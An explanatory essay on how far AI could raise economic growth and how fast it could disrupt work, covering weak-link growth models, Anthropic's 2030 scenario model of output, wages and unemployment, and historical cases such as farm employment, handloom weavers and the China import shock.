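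These figures assume that workers can move to the remaining work, and that a former translator would do it as well as the people already doing it. If nobody moved, the ceilings at σ = 0.5 would be only 1.4, 2 and 10. Jones and Tonetti make this harsher assumption in their best-known examples. Software is about 2 percent of the economy, and they calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less at their preferred 0.3. If cognitive work accounted for a third of GDP and AI did all of it for free, output would rise by 18 percent.

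The 18 percent figure assumes that half the workforce loses its work to AI and does nothing else. If those workers all took up the remaining human tasks, with the same machines and buildings as before, the gain would be about 48 percent. Some of them couldn't, at least for years, so the actual gain would fall between the two figures. The Conversable Economist quotes a similar result of Jones's, in which cognitive labour is half of all inputs and making it free raises GDP by 19 percent, but that result requires a σ of only about 0.2.

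Acemoglu's estimate is so small because he expected AI to take on little of the work and to save only a seventh of its cost, not because of weak links. If the 4.6 percent of work in his calculation became free and σ were 0.5, the gain could reach at most about 10 percent, fifteen times his figure. Rapid progress in AI capabilities can change both of his assumptions, but it can raise that limit only by extending AI to new tasks.

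### How fast the ceiling has been rising

Weak links have not stopped growth in the past, because machines kept taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. At σ = 0.3, the formula implies that this raised the ceiling about sixfold, or 2.5 percent a year. That is close to the 2.3 percent annual growth they measure in labour productivity, adjusted for the labour share, over the same period.

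They also estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have disappeared. By their estimate, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs, so the main benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

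The weak point is the data on past automation, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The claim that the ceiling explains American growth depends on these data, though the arithmetic of the ceiling does not.

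The formula can also be used to calculate how quickly AI would have to take over tasks to produce explosive growth. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. For the ceiling to rise by 30 percent a year at σ = 0.3, AI would have to take over about 17 percent of them each year, ten times the historical pace. At σ = 0.5, it would have to take over about 12 percent. The formula doesn't rule that out, but the tasks would have to include nursing, plumbing and management as well as programming, and people would have to hand them over.

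Jones and Tonetti run two simulations of the future in which automation speeds up research as well as production. In one, machines keep improving at their past pace across private business. Growth then rises slowly to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than at a constant growth rate. Whether people must do some tasks forever makes no visible difference for the next 75 years, so people could not tell from decades of steady growth whether full automation was coming.

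In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income means the model no longer describes anything real. In updated figures that Jones presented at Stanford in May 2026, growth in this simulation reached 13 percent by 2040. He and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. Still, even a model built to show how weak links "tame" an explosion can produce double-digit growth within 15 years.

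### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI could in theory make economic growth explode, since even a slightly extended textbook growth model produces an explosion with harmless-looking numbers. They also think an explosion in AI capability is already under way. But they question five usually unstated assumptions in such models, all of which must hold for growth to reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years.

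- **Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** The last section's evidence on adoption bears on this, and so does the gap between 1.7 and 17 percent a year.
- **People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.** They may not. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value because another person provides them. If a family's software, films and legal advice become almost free, it may spend the savings on a house near a good school, and AI cannot make more land there.
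- **Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** A million new human workers would also be a million new customers, whereas AI workers buy nothing for themselves. If wages fell and owners saved most of the profits, firms might see little reason to build.
- **AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.** A long failure of the payment system would subtract from output just when AI was supposed to be adding to it.
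- **AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.** Recent estimates put the self-improvement loop close to the point where it would sustain itself, but not clearly past it.

If each of these five assumptions had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold 17 percent of the time. But they are not independent. AI good enough to automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere, and it might help defend computers as well as attack them. An assumption can also fail partly without stopping growth, which could survive a few expensive cyberattacks. The list is more useful as a set of things to check than as a proof that rapid growth will not happen.

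Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI expect so much growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. Programmers at an AI company may well see their output multiply, but most of the economy lies outside AI companies. They mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics as other possible reasons. Imas has since joined the industry. Jewish World Review reports that he recently went to work for Google.

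Their own baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year, which they do not call a forecast, is much higher than the growth in Acemoglu's calculation or in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. Moll also joined the bet against 15 percent growth described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its earlier peak within a year by the end of 2033, and wins $10,000 from him if it does not. Three other people, not including Imas, made bets on the same terms, bringing the total stakes to $60,000 against $240,000.

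At those odds, the bet is attractive to Moll if he thinks the chance of such growth is below 20 percent, and to MacAskill if he thinks it is higher. Somebody who thought the chance was 15 percent would side with Moll, although almost no economist would have put it that high ten years ago. Moll would also win if growth ran at 10 percent a year from 2028 on, which would transform the economy by most standards. The result will provide some evidence about explosive growth but little about whether weak links matter.

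### What people want to buy

Most studies of AI and growth focus on how much more the economy could produce. Diane Coyle thinks researchers should also ask what people want the extra output for. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), she argues that growth comes from solving problems people still have, and that a technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem.

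Coyle's main examples are printing and electric light. A monk copying books by hand in 1450 might have seen Gutenberg's press and predicted that printing would become the main source of growth. Printing changed religion, science and literacy, but it now makes up 0.5 percent of UK GDP. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the time a person had to work to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second. Electricity generation is about 2 percent of UK GDP. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same way as it gets cheaper, and spending to shift towards things that depend on trust and human relationships.

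Coyle's prediction about AI's share follows from a σ below 1. But a technology can take a small share of spending and still produce an enormous gain. In the ten-task economy, the three free tasks end up with no share of spending, yet output doubles. If electricity disappeared, Britain would lose far more than 2 percent of its output. Coyle acknowledges this when she calls such technologies both fundamental and unimportant. The shares of printing and electricity are therefore evidence of where money goes, not of how much a technology has done.

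Her point about demand is stronger. Making something cheap helps only if people have a use for more of it. A thousand times as many advertisements or legal letters would add little that anybody wants, while a cure for a common cancer would add a great deal. The effect of AI therefore depends on which problems it solves, and test scores don't measure how much people value the solutions.

### Replies

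People who expect faster growth often argue first that σ is higher. Making half of all work free raises output less than threefold if σ is 0.3, but tenfold if it is 0.7. GATE uses about 0.6, and Tadepalli, whose model of AI research has the same ceiling, uses 0.61 for research tasks. The historical estimates may be a poor guide because they come from periods when no machine could do general cognitive work, but there is no obvious reason to think they are too low rather than too high. Even if σ is 0.7, there is still a ceiling on output.

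A better reply is that researchers and companies can choose which tasks to automate. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) observes that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, people will pay a fortune for a task that holds back the whole economy, so firms have a strong reason to aim their research at it. The same essay argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model includes no AI workers that a company can copy, and no AI research that improves AI faster than other technology. The essay's author admits that such additions are far easier to suggest than to model.

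Jones and Tonetti list some physical tasks that they expect people to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog, predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks economic growth requires. It also predicts that general-purpose robots will arrive around then, that humans will no longer be the weak links, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040, though shortages of energy and materials would still impose limits.

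If robots arrive on that schedule, σ between human tasks will stop mattering, but the evidence for the schedule is thin. It consists mostly of AI's progress at cognitive tasks, which the blogger assumes will carry over to physical ones, and a few demonstrations of robot dexterity. Jones's example, the slow arrival of self-driving cars, suggests that robots could take longer. General AI may well shorten such delays, but robots also have to be built, and each one can work in only one house at a time.

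Even a limited gain in output can involve a very large change. In the ten-task economy, doubling output requires 30 percent of all workers to take up different work. Workers who can do the remaining tasks benefit, because people pay for scarce tasks. In his May talk, Jones used this to explain why radiologists' pay has gone up, saying that AI does part of their work and makes the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job. He also believes that AI will change much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He argues that a change can be just as big in the end if it takes 30 years instead of five.

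Acemoglu's estimate of the growth effect is among the lowest, yet in July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI was likely to displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. He had made his productivity estimate two years earlier and may have raised it since, but the two estimates are compatible. A firm that replaces a clerk paid $50,000 a year with a system that costs $48,000 a year eliminates a job but saves only $2,000 a year.

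## A model that separates capability, use and displacement

The example of the clerk shows that AI can displace workers while adding almost nothing to output, so the amount of AI in the economy and its effect on workers are separate questions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, models them separately. It first sets the *pace* of AI, meaning how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how much they gain from each use. It then sets how *disruptive* that amount of AI is for workers. From these inputs it calculates US output, wages and unemployment up to the start of 2030.

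The model has three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme, with no probabilities attached. They are worked examples of what different assumptions would imply. Anthropic's online version, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers enter their own assumptions.

### The inputs

The model divides workers into two groups. The first group, 62 percent of US workers, has cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). In the model, AI directly affects only this group's tasks. It affects everyone else, from electricians to care assistants, indirectly through wages and competition for jobs.

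Six inputs matter most:

- **Tasks within reach (m)** is the share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can affect.
- **Share used (d)** is the part of that work for which people actually use AI.
- **Gain per use (a)** is the rise in productivity each time they do. It is a natural logarithm, so 0.45 means 57 percent more output for the same cost.
- **Automation share** is the part of AI's work that counts as automation. The rest is augmentation.
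- **New tasks** is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.
- **Ease of changing occupation** is how far a job search in the other group of occupations counts, compared with a search in one's own. At 0.17, it counts about a sixth as much.

The pace of AI depends on m, d and a. The other three inputs determine how disruptive it is.

| Input | Starting value | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
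|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within reach (m) | 14 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share used (d) | 10 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Gain per use (a) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | About 50 to 75 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New tasks per automated task | About 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

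The starting values come from data of uneven quality. For the share used, Korinek and colleagues began with a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, then chose a lower figure because those firms use it for only some of their work. The range for automation comes from conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. About half of the conversations in the chat app, and three quarters of those through other companies' software, looked like handing a task to Claude rather than getting help with it. The figure for new tasks is an estimate for 1987 to 2017. In the previous four decades, new tasks appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones.

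The 2030 values are assumptions that Korinek and colleagues chose to cover the range of published predictions, from the small productivity gain Acemoglu predicts to the rapid takeoff in *AI 2027*.

### From tasks to GDP

The substantial scenario shows how the inputs combine:

1. AI can affect 30 percent of all work, and people use it for 40 percent of that. AI therefore has a part in 12 percent of all work.
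2. The gain on each use is 0.45, and 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054.
3. The gain applies to work that people used to do, which accounts for 60 percent of income. TFP therefore rises by about 0.6 × 0.054 = 0.032, or roughly 3 percent.

GDP rises by much more, 8.3 percent, because AI that does tasks by itself needs computers, power and buildings, and this extra capital also adds to output. By 2030 the economy has 14 percent more capital than it would have without AI.

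The TFP calculation does not include the automation share. If AI cuts the cost of reviewing a contract by a third, the economy gains the same amount whether AI reviews the contract alone or helps a lawyer do it. But when AI does it alone, the lawyer's entire fee goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is small.

### The three scenarios

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
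|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Labour share | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
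| Wages in cognitive jobs, against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Wages in other jobs, against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |

The modest scenario is not disruptive by any of the usual measures. Over four years, it adds about as much output as ten months of ordinary growth.

In the substantial scenario, GDP grows slightly faster than in the best year of the 1990s, which is far below every threshold for explosive growth. Unemployment stays within its normal range. Only about 2.5 percent of all workers lose a cognitive job, and most of them have found other work by 2030. But the labour share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

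Most of that shift would also be hard to reverse. Part of the fall in the labour share occurs because capital earns a higher return while it is scarce and firms are still building it. Korinek and colleagues reran the scenario with as much capital as firms wanted at the normal return, and the labour share still fell to 57 percent. Three of the four points would therefore remain after the shortage ended, unless something else changed. The substantial scenario is thus disruptive if judged by how people earn their income, though it falls short of a new industrial revolution.

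The extreme scenario is disruptive by nearly every measure. Unemployment is above its 1982 peak, and about 13 percent of all workers have left or lost cognitive jobs. Total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, although the economy is a third larger, so the owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Restoring cognitive workers' incomes to what they would have been without AI would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP. This is roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, the main US programmes for older people.

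Even so, growth in the extreme scenario falls well short of Davidson's 30 percent threshold, which in any case refers to the whole world. Moll would probably lose his bet against 15 percent growth in this scenario. Moll and Imas use the model to support their own case, noting that growth reaches double digits only in this scenario.

The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027 because they all start from the same data. Little change in the 2026 statistics is therefore compatible with all three. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, though a recession or another shock could hide the early signs.

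### Rising capability with no rise in use

Multiplying m, d and a gives a rough idea of what a capability gain could do by itself. The figures below are illustrative approximations because the product leaves out new capital, unemployment and price changes.

| Case | m × d × a | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 | 0.0042 |
| Modest scenario | 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 | 0.012 |
| Extreme capability, today's share used | 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.80 | 0.04 |
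| Today's capability, used wherever it can be | 0.14 × 1.00 × 0.30 | 0.042 |
| Substantial scenario | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 0.054 |
| Extreme scenario | 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 | 0.24 |

If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people still used it for only a tenth of what it could do, the product would be nearly ten times its present level. That is between the modest and substantial scenarios, and only a sixth of the extreme one. Solving the model's equations for this case, without unemployment, gives a GDP about 5.6 percent above the no-AI path. Capability gains alone would make the country noticeably richer, but most of the extreme scenario would not happen.

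The same arithmetic also supports the opposing argument, that a very capable AI could have a large effect even if adoption rose slowly. With extreme capability, people would only have to use AI for 13.5 percent of the work within its reach, rather than 10 percent, to match the substantial scenario's product. If they used it for 20 percent, as in the modest scenario, the product would be 0.08, well above the substantial scenario's.

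Both results overstate the effect of capability because they attribute the whole gain per use to it. The gain also depends on how much checking the work needs and whether the firm has reorganised around AI. If better AI raised the share of tasks within reach to 50 percent but the gain per use stayed at 0.30, the product would be 0.015, close to the modest scenario.

The starting value of m is also a doubtful measure of capability. Korinek and colleagues based it on the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude, giving half weight to use as an assistant. That share measures where people have begun to use AI, which may be much less than what AI can do. In 2024, Acemoglu had already put the share of work AI could affect at 19.9 percent.

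The mistake would not change the result for output today, because m and d affect it only through their product. AI has a part in 1.4 percent of work whether it can do 14 percent and people use a tenth of that, or it can do 28 percent and people use a twentieth. But the mistake would change the capability-only calculation, which combines extreme capability with today's share used. If people use a twentieth of what AI can do, the product there is 0.02 instead of 0.04.

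### Whether capability and use are independent

The capability-only calculation is possible because the model has no link between capability and use. Korinek and colleagues set the path of each by hand, and no firm in the model responds to better AI by adopting it. Yet the first two positions in the debate disagree about whether better AI leads to adoption.

Defenders of the strong claim would say that d cannot stay at 10 percent while m and a rise sharply, since firms would be giving up enormous savings. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that licensing, liability and reorganisation limit d regardless of m and a. Each view enters the model as a choice of numbers, so the results are not evidence for either. The three scenarios don't help either, because capability and use rise together in all of them. Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require both AI that improves itself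 and fast adoption.

According to NPR's September 2026 report on the model, Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread more slowly than people think.

Recent data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, point the same way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1 percent. One month of data is weak evidence, and a firm that already pays can use AI for far more of its work without changing this figure. Ramp's economist thought coding agents were the only AI product that clearly raised productivity for most of the office workers who used it. If he is right, the most capable product is also the most useful, which fits the claim that capability leads to use.

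Comparison with the GATE model shows how much depends on these assumptions. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could pass 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. In the substantial scenario AI can also affect 30 percent of tasks, but growth is 5.4 percent. The models differ in many ways, and GATE covers the whole world, but much of the gap must come from what happens after AI can do the tasks. GATE has no delay in adoption and far more investment, whereas in the substantial scenario people use AI for only two fifths of what it can do.

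### The same amount of AI, with different effects on workers

The inputs for disruptiveness can change who gains even if AI's abilities and use stay the same. In one test, Korinek and colleagues kept m, d and a at their substantial values but set the other inputs to their worst values for workers. AI automated 90 percent of the work it did, no new tasks appeared, changing occupation was as hard as in the extreme scenario, and firms could not easily add capital.

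GDP was still 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, close to the original 8.3 percent. But total pay fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, or about 7 percent of what workers would otherwise have earned. Restoring the incomes of cognitive workers would have taken 84 percent of the economic gain. In the extreme scenario, which has far more AI, it would take a little over a third, because the gain is much larger. A less impressive technology could therefore lead to a harder political fight over compensation.

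Two further inputs strongly affect workers, and neither is well measured. One is how much the supply of capital grows when its return rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent that firms pay for capital. With that assumption, average wages in the extreme scenario are 9.7 percent above the no-AI path. If capital grew by only 1 percent for the same rise in rent, wages would be 9.2 percent below that path, and if capital were unlimited at the normal return, they would be 30 percent above it. Whether AI raises or lowers the average wage in this period might therefore depend on how fast the world can build data centres and power stations.

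The other is how quickly pay in cognitive jobs falls when demand for the work falls. In the extreme scenario:

| Pay in cognitive jobs adjusts | Cognitive wages, against the no-AI path | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|
| At once | −42 percent | 3.1 percent |
| By half of the gap each year (the standard assumption) | −11.5 percent | 11.9 percent |
| By a tenth of the gap each year | +2.8 percent | 15.2 percent |

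Economists don't agree on how fast pay adjusts. Pay rarely falls for people who keep their jobs, but those who lose a job and find another often accept 10 to 20 percent less. The table also shows that unemployment can be a misleading measure of disruption. If pay adjusted at once, unemployment would be lower than it is today, but the average office worker would earn 42 percent less than without AI.

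### What the model leaves out

Some omissions probably make the model's estimates of the effects too low. The model doesn't include robots that take over physical work, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. If capable robots arrived sooner, the workers who gain most in the extreme scenario, such as builders and drivers, could lose their advantage.

The model also includes very little feedback from AI to research. The share of GDP that goes to research rises slowly, and by the same amount with or without AI. AI therefore adds to research only by making GDP larger, and new ideas take decades to add up. In the extreme scenario, research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. Research in the model also doesn't improve AI itself. If AI speeds up its own development, the user has to enter the result as higher values of m and a, so the self-improvement loop that *AI 2027* depends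 on cannot arise within the model. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound.

Other omissions make the results look too optimistic. The model calculates what the economy can produce and assumes that somebody buys it. Nolan points out that people who lose their jobs normally spend less, so other people lose their jobs too. Such a slump would reduce output and raise unemployment, most of all in the extreme scenario. The model also assumes that displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn the same as everyone else there, whereas a 50-year-old accountant who becomes an electrician would start near the bottom of the pay scale.

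Politics could change the results in either direction. The model leaves out local opposition to data centres, which could slow the growth of capital, and the possibility that governments pause AI development. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophe. Gizmodo reports that the most extreme settings in the online version produce an economy 50 percent larger than today's with nearly 30 percent unemployment. A real economy with unemployment that high would be unlikely to keep growing without a financial crisis or a change in government policy, so results near that limit are not very informative.

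Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft. Their criticism led Korinek and colleagues to let the return on capital rise and to let wages in the two groups diverge, so earlier drafts would have missed much of what the results now show about inequality. Anthropic lists other objections that it has not yet resolved:

- The model does not follow individual workers, so it gives only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs them.
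- Occupations exposed to AI might grow instead of shrinking.
- The extreme scenario may be better understood as a thought experiment.
- The modest scenario may understate effects that are already visible.
- The model leaves out the extra demand created by building data centres.
- AI might speed up technological progress by more than the model allows.

The objection about growing occupations is the most serious for the employment results. When cognitive work gets cheaper in the model, demand for it never rises enough to keep everyone in it employed, because Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. They acknowledge that some published estimates are above one. If the elasticity were high enough, demand for contract reviews, for example, could grow faster than AI reduced the labour each one needed, as long as people still did part of the work.

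Korinek and his four co-authors work for Anthropic, which sells the technology they are studying. They write that the views are their own, and the reviewers did not endorse the conclusions. An AI company may benefit if investors expect enormous growth, though it has less reason to publicize 12 percent unemployment. Anyone can check the arithmetic because the equations and inputs are public, but the possible conflict of interest matters more for the choice of scenarios. Readers may assume that the three evenly spaced scenarios are equally likely, and nothing in the model supports that.

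## Whether speed makes a change disruptive

In the extreme scenario, about 13 percent of American workers leave or lose cognitive jobs within four years. Farming lost about three times that share of the workforce during the 20th century, but over several generations. If the harm comes from speed, the pace of AI may matter more than the eventual size of the change. Otherwise, people could lose a great deal to AI even if no single year seems alarming.

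### Why costs can rise faster than speed

Every occupation loses people all the time. If careers last about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of the people in a trade retire each year, and others move to different work. An employer who needs fewer workers can often leave their places empty and dismiss nobody. Dismissals begin when jobs disappear faster than people leave:

workers forced out in a year = jobs lost − (number of workers × normal exit rate)

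If the result is negative, the employer still hires newcomers.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that American workers moved from disrupted jobs to unaffected ones at a rate of 2.7 percent a year if they had routine jobs that machines could do, and 1.8 percent a year if they worked in industries that competed with Chinese imports.

In a hypothetical occupation with 100,000 workers, 2.5 percent retire and 2 percent move to other work each year. Half of the jobs then disappear at a steady pace.

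| Time for half the jobs to go | Jobs lost per year | Normal exits in the first year | Workers forced out in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1,667 | 4,500 | None |
| 15 years | 3,333 | 4,500 | About 3,400 |
| 10 years | 5,000 | 4,500 | About 15,000 |
| 5 years | 10,000 | 4,500 | 32,000 |

If the decline in jobs takes 30 years, retirements and moves account for all of it. Shortening the decline from 15 years to 5 triples its speed but forces out about nine times as many people.

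That number cannot keep climbing so fast, because only 50,000 jobs are at stake, but other harms keep growing. Suppose local colleges can retrain 2,000 people a year. About 900 people are still waiting for a place at the end of the ten-year decline, compared with 22,000 at the end of the five-year decline. Retraining also has to pay off before the next change arrives. A course that costs $60,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $10,000 a year takes six years to pay for itself, so it is a bad investment if AI takes over the new job after four.

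Part of the harm falls on people who never had the job. Employers still hire about 2,800 newcomers into the occupation in the first year of the 30-year decline, but none during the five-year decline.

The example also assumes that other occupations are hiring. AI could shrink many of them at once, and people seldom quit when they have no other job to go to, so the exit rate might fall when it needed to rise.

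Lehr and Restrepo's model supports slowing the use of a new technology, at least for a while. They calculate that the automation of routine jobs left the affected workers 1 to 3 percent worse off over their lifetimes. A tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on the machines between 1985 and 1995, phased out afterwards, would have removed that loss and might have left them up to 1 percent better off. But the model shows no overall gain from slower technological progress itself. A modest tax mostly deters uses that were barely worthwhile, and the government can share out the revenue, whereas slower invention makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue.

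### What rapid AI progress would add

Cunningham and colleagues don't think AI progress is yet speeding itself up without outside help, but they consider what would happen if it did. Several generations of progress could then arrive in a short period. They think the costs of moving workers between jobs might rise with speed, institutions might fall behind, and progress might be uneven across fields, but they don't quantify these effects.

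Lawmaking is a familiar case of institutions falling behind. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered. Three years is normal for a major law. If AI changed as much in six months as it now does in three years, a law that took three years to pass would apply to systems that companies had long since replaced. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might briefly give political elites extra power, which they could use to take control of the institutions meant to restrain them.

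Uneven progress matters because one part of society often has to process what another part produces. Suppose a patent office receives and decides 1,000 applications a month. If AI doubles the applications overnight, the office has a backlog of 12,000 after a year, which is a year's work. If the doubling takes ten years, the office can keep up by adding about 7 percent to its staff each year.

People may also react to a technology before it has any effect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares this with a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. He argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause major social conflict. Hollywood writers, for instance, demanded limits on AI in their 2023 strike, well before it had taken many of their jobs. If Jedlička is right, disruption depends partly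 on how fast beliefs change, and even a slowly developing technology could cause a sudden upheaval. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and the strike was much smaller than the conflict he describes.

### A century of leaving the farm

Farms employed close to half of American workers in the early 20th century and only a tiny share by the 21st, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston 2021) reports that the number of people living on farms peaked at 32.5 million in 1916, nearly a third of the country, and fell to an estimated 4.5 million in 2017. The average decline was about 2 percent a year, slower than the normal rate of retirement in the example above.

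Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, found that new generations entering the labour market accounted for nearly half of the worldwide fall in farm employment. When a farmer's daughter becomes a teacher, the number of farm workers can fall without anyone losing a job.

The young left farming partly because they had gained education and skills, according to evidence Porzio and colleagues drew from a new dataset of policy reforms. Rising skills account for 40 percent of the fall in farm employment if prices are held fixed, and for about half as much once prices and wages adjust. Having thirty years to adjust would therefore help today's office workers less if their children had no obviously better trade to learn.

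The decline was also much faster than average between 1945 and 1970, when the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 16 to 4 percent, or about 5 percent a year. Tractors and mechanical cotton pickers replaced sharecroppers across the South, and millions of Black southerners moved to northern and western cities, where many faced low pay and segregated housing.

Even without that period, the move off the farm was disruptive, though it took a century, because it was a large, hard-to-reverse change in how people worked and earned. The slow pace mainly reduced the number of people who had to start again in mid-career.

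### British wages and the handloom weavers

Early industrialisation in Britain was slow by modern standards, but most workers gained little from it for two generations. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Historians disagree about the early wage figures because they measure the cost of living differently, and some find a larger rise.

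By Allen's figures, output per worker grew by about 0.6 percent a year in the first period. Almost nobody would call that rapid, so speed can't explain why wages fell behind. Allen argues that the new industries needed a great deal of scarce capital, so most of the gain went to profits until investment caught up. The substantial scenario for AI has a milder version of the same problem, because capital earns extra returns while firms are still building it.

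Cotton handloom weaving in Britain declined quickly, from about 240,000 weavers in 1830 to about 43,000 in 1850, a fall of more than 8 percent a year. But most of the harm to weavers came earlier. Weaving was easy to learn, and people kept entering the trade. Cash pay had dropped to well under half its level at the start of the century before the number of weavers began to fall, so a count of jobs would not have shown that they were becoming poor.

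Textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička uses both revolts as evidence that people resist technological change, though he accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. Parliament made breaking textile machines a capital crime within about a year of the first attacks, but it did not set up a royal commission on handloom weavers' poverty until 1837. By the time the commission finished in 1841, the trade was collapsing. The state could act quickly when it wanted to protect the machines, so how long institutions take to respond depends partly on whose problem it is.

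### American towns and Chinese imports

The growth of Chinese imports after 1990 is the best-measured recent case of a fast shock. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States that differed in how many factories they had making goods China also made, such as furniture and clothing. American demand can also raise imports, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's rise. Places more exposed to Chinese competition lost more factory jobs and had higher unemployment and lower wages. The economists attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition.

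Nationally, this was small compared with ordinary job turnover. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues later estimated the total at up to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, or about 200,000 a year. More than 50 million Americans leave or lose a job in an ordinary year.

It was severe for the people affected. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that the average worker in an exposed industry lost half a year's earnings between 1992 and 2007, compared with similar workers elsewhere. In their own model, the affected workers, who made up 1.6 percent of the workforce, were 9.5 to 12 percent worse off over their lifetimes. Averaged over all workers, the loss is less than 0.2 percent, which would hardly show up in national statistics.

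Few people moved to towns with more work, although economists had expected them to. Import competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but its effects were still visible in 2019. In a 2025 study, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two other economists found that total employment in the affected places had recovered by then, mostly because people too young to work when the shock came had found jobs outside manufacturing, often in poorly paid services. Most of the former factory workers had not moved into the new jobs. As in farming, much of the adjustment happened through a new generation of workers, but this time the older workers had already lost their jobs.

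Cunningham and colleagues suggest that speed may have worsened the losses from the China shock. But those losses were also concentrated, which makes the shock weaker evidence about speed than it looks. When a town's main employer closes, local shops lose business and house prices fall, whether the factory took five years to fail or fifteen. Lehr and Restrepo's calculations also suggest that a slower shock would have helped only a little. A temporary tax of 5 to 10 percent on Chinese imports, phased out by about 2005, would have reduced the workers' loss to just under 9 percent. Only 1.8 percent of these workers found a way out each year, so ten extra years would have let about one in six do so.

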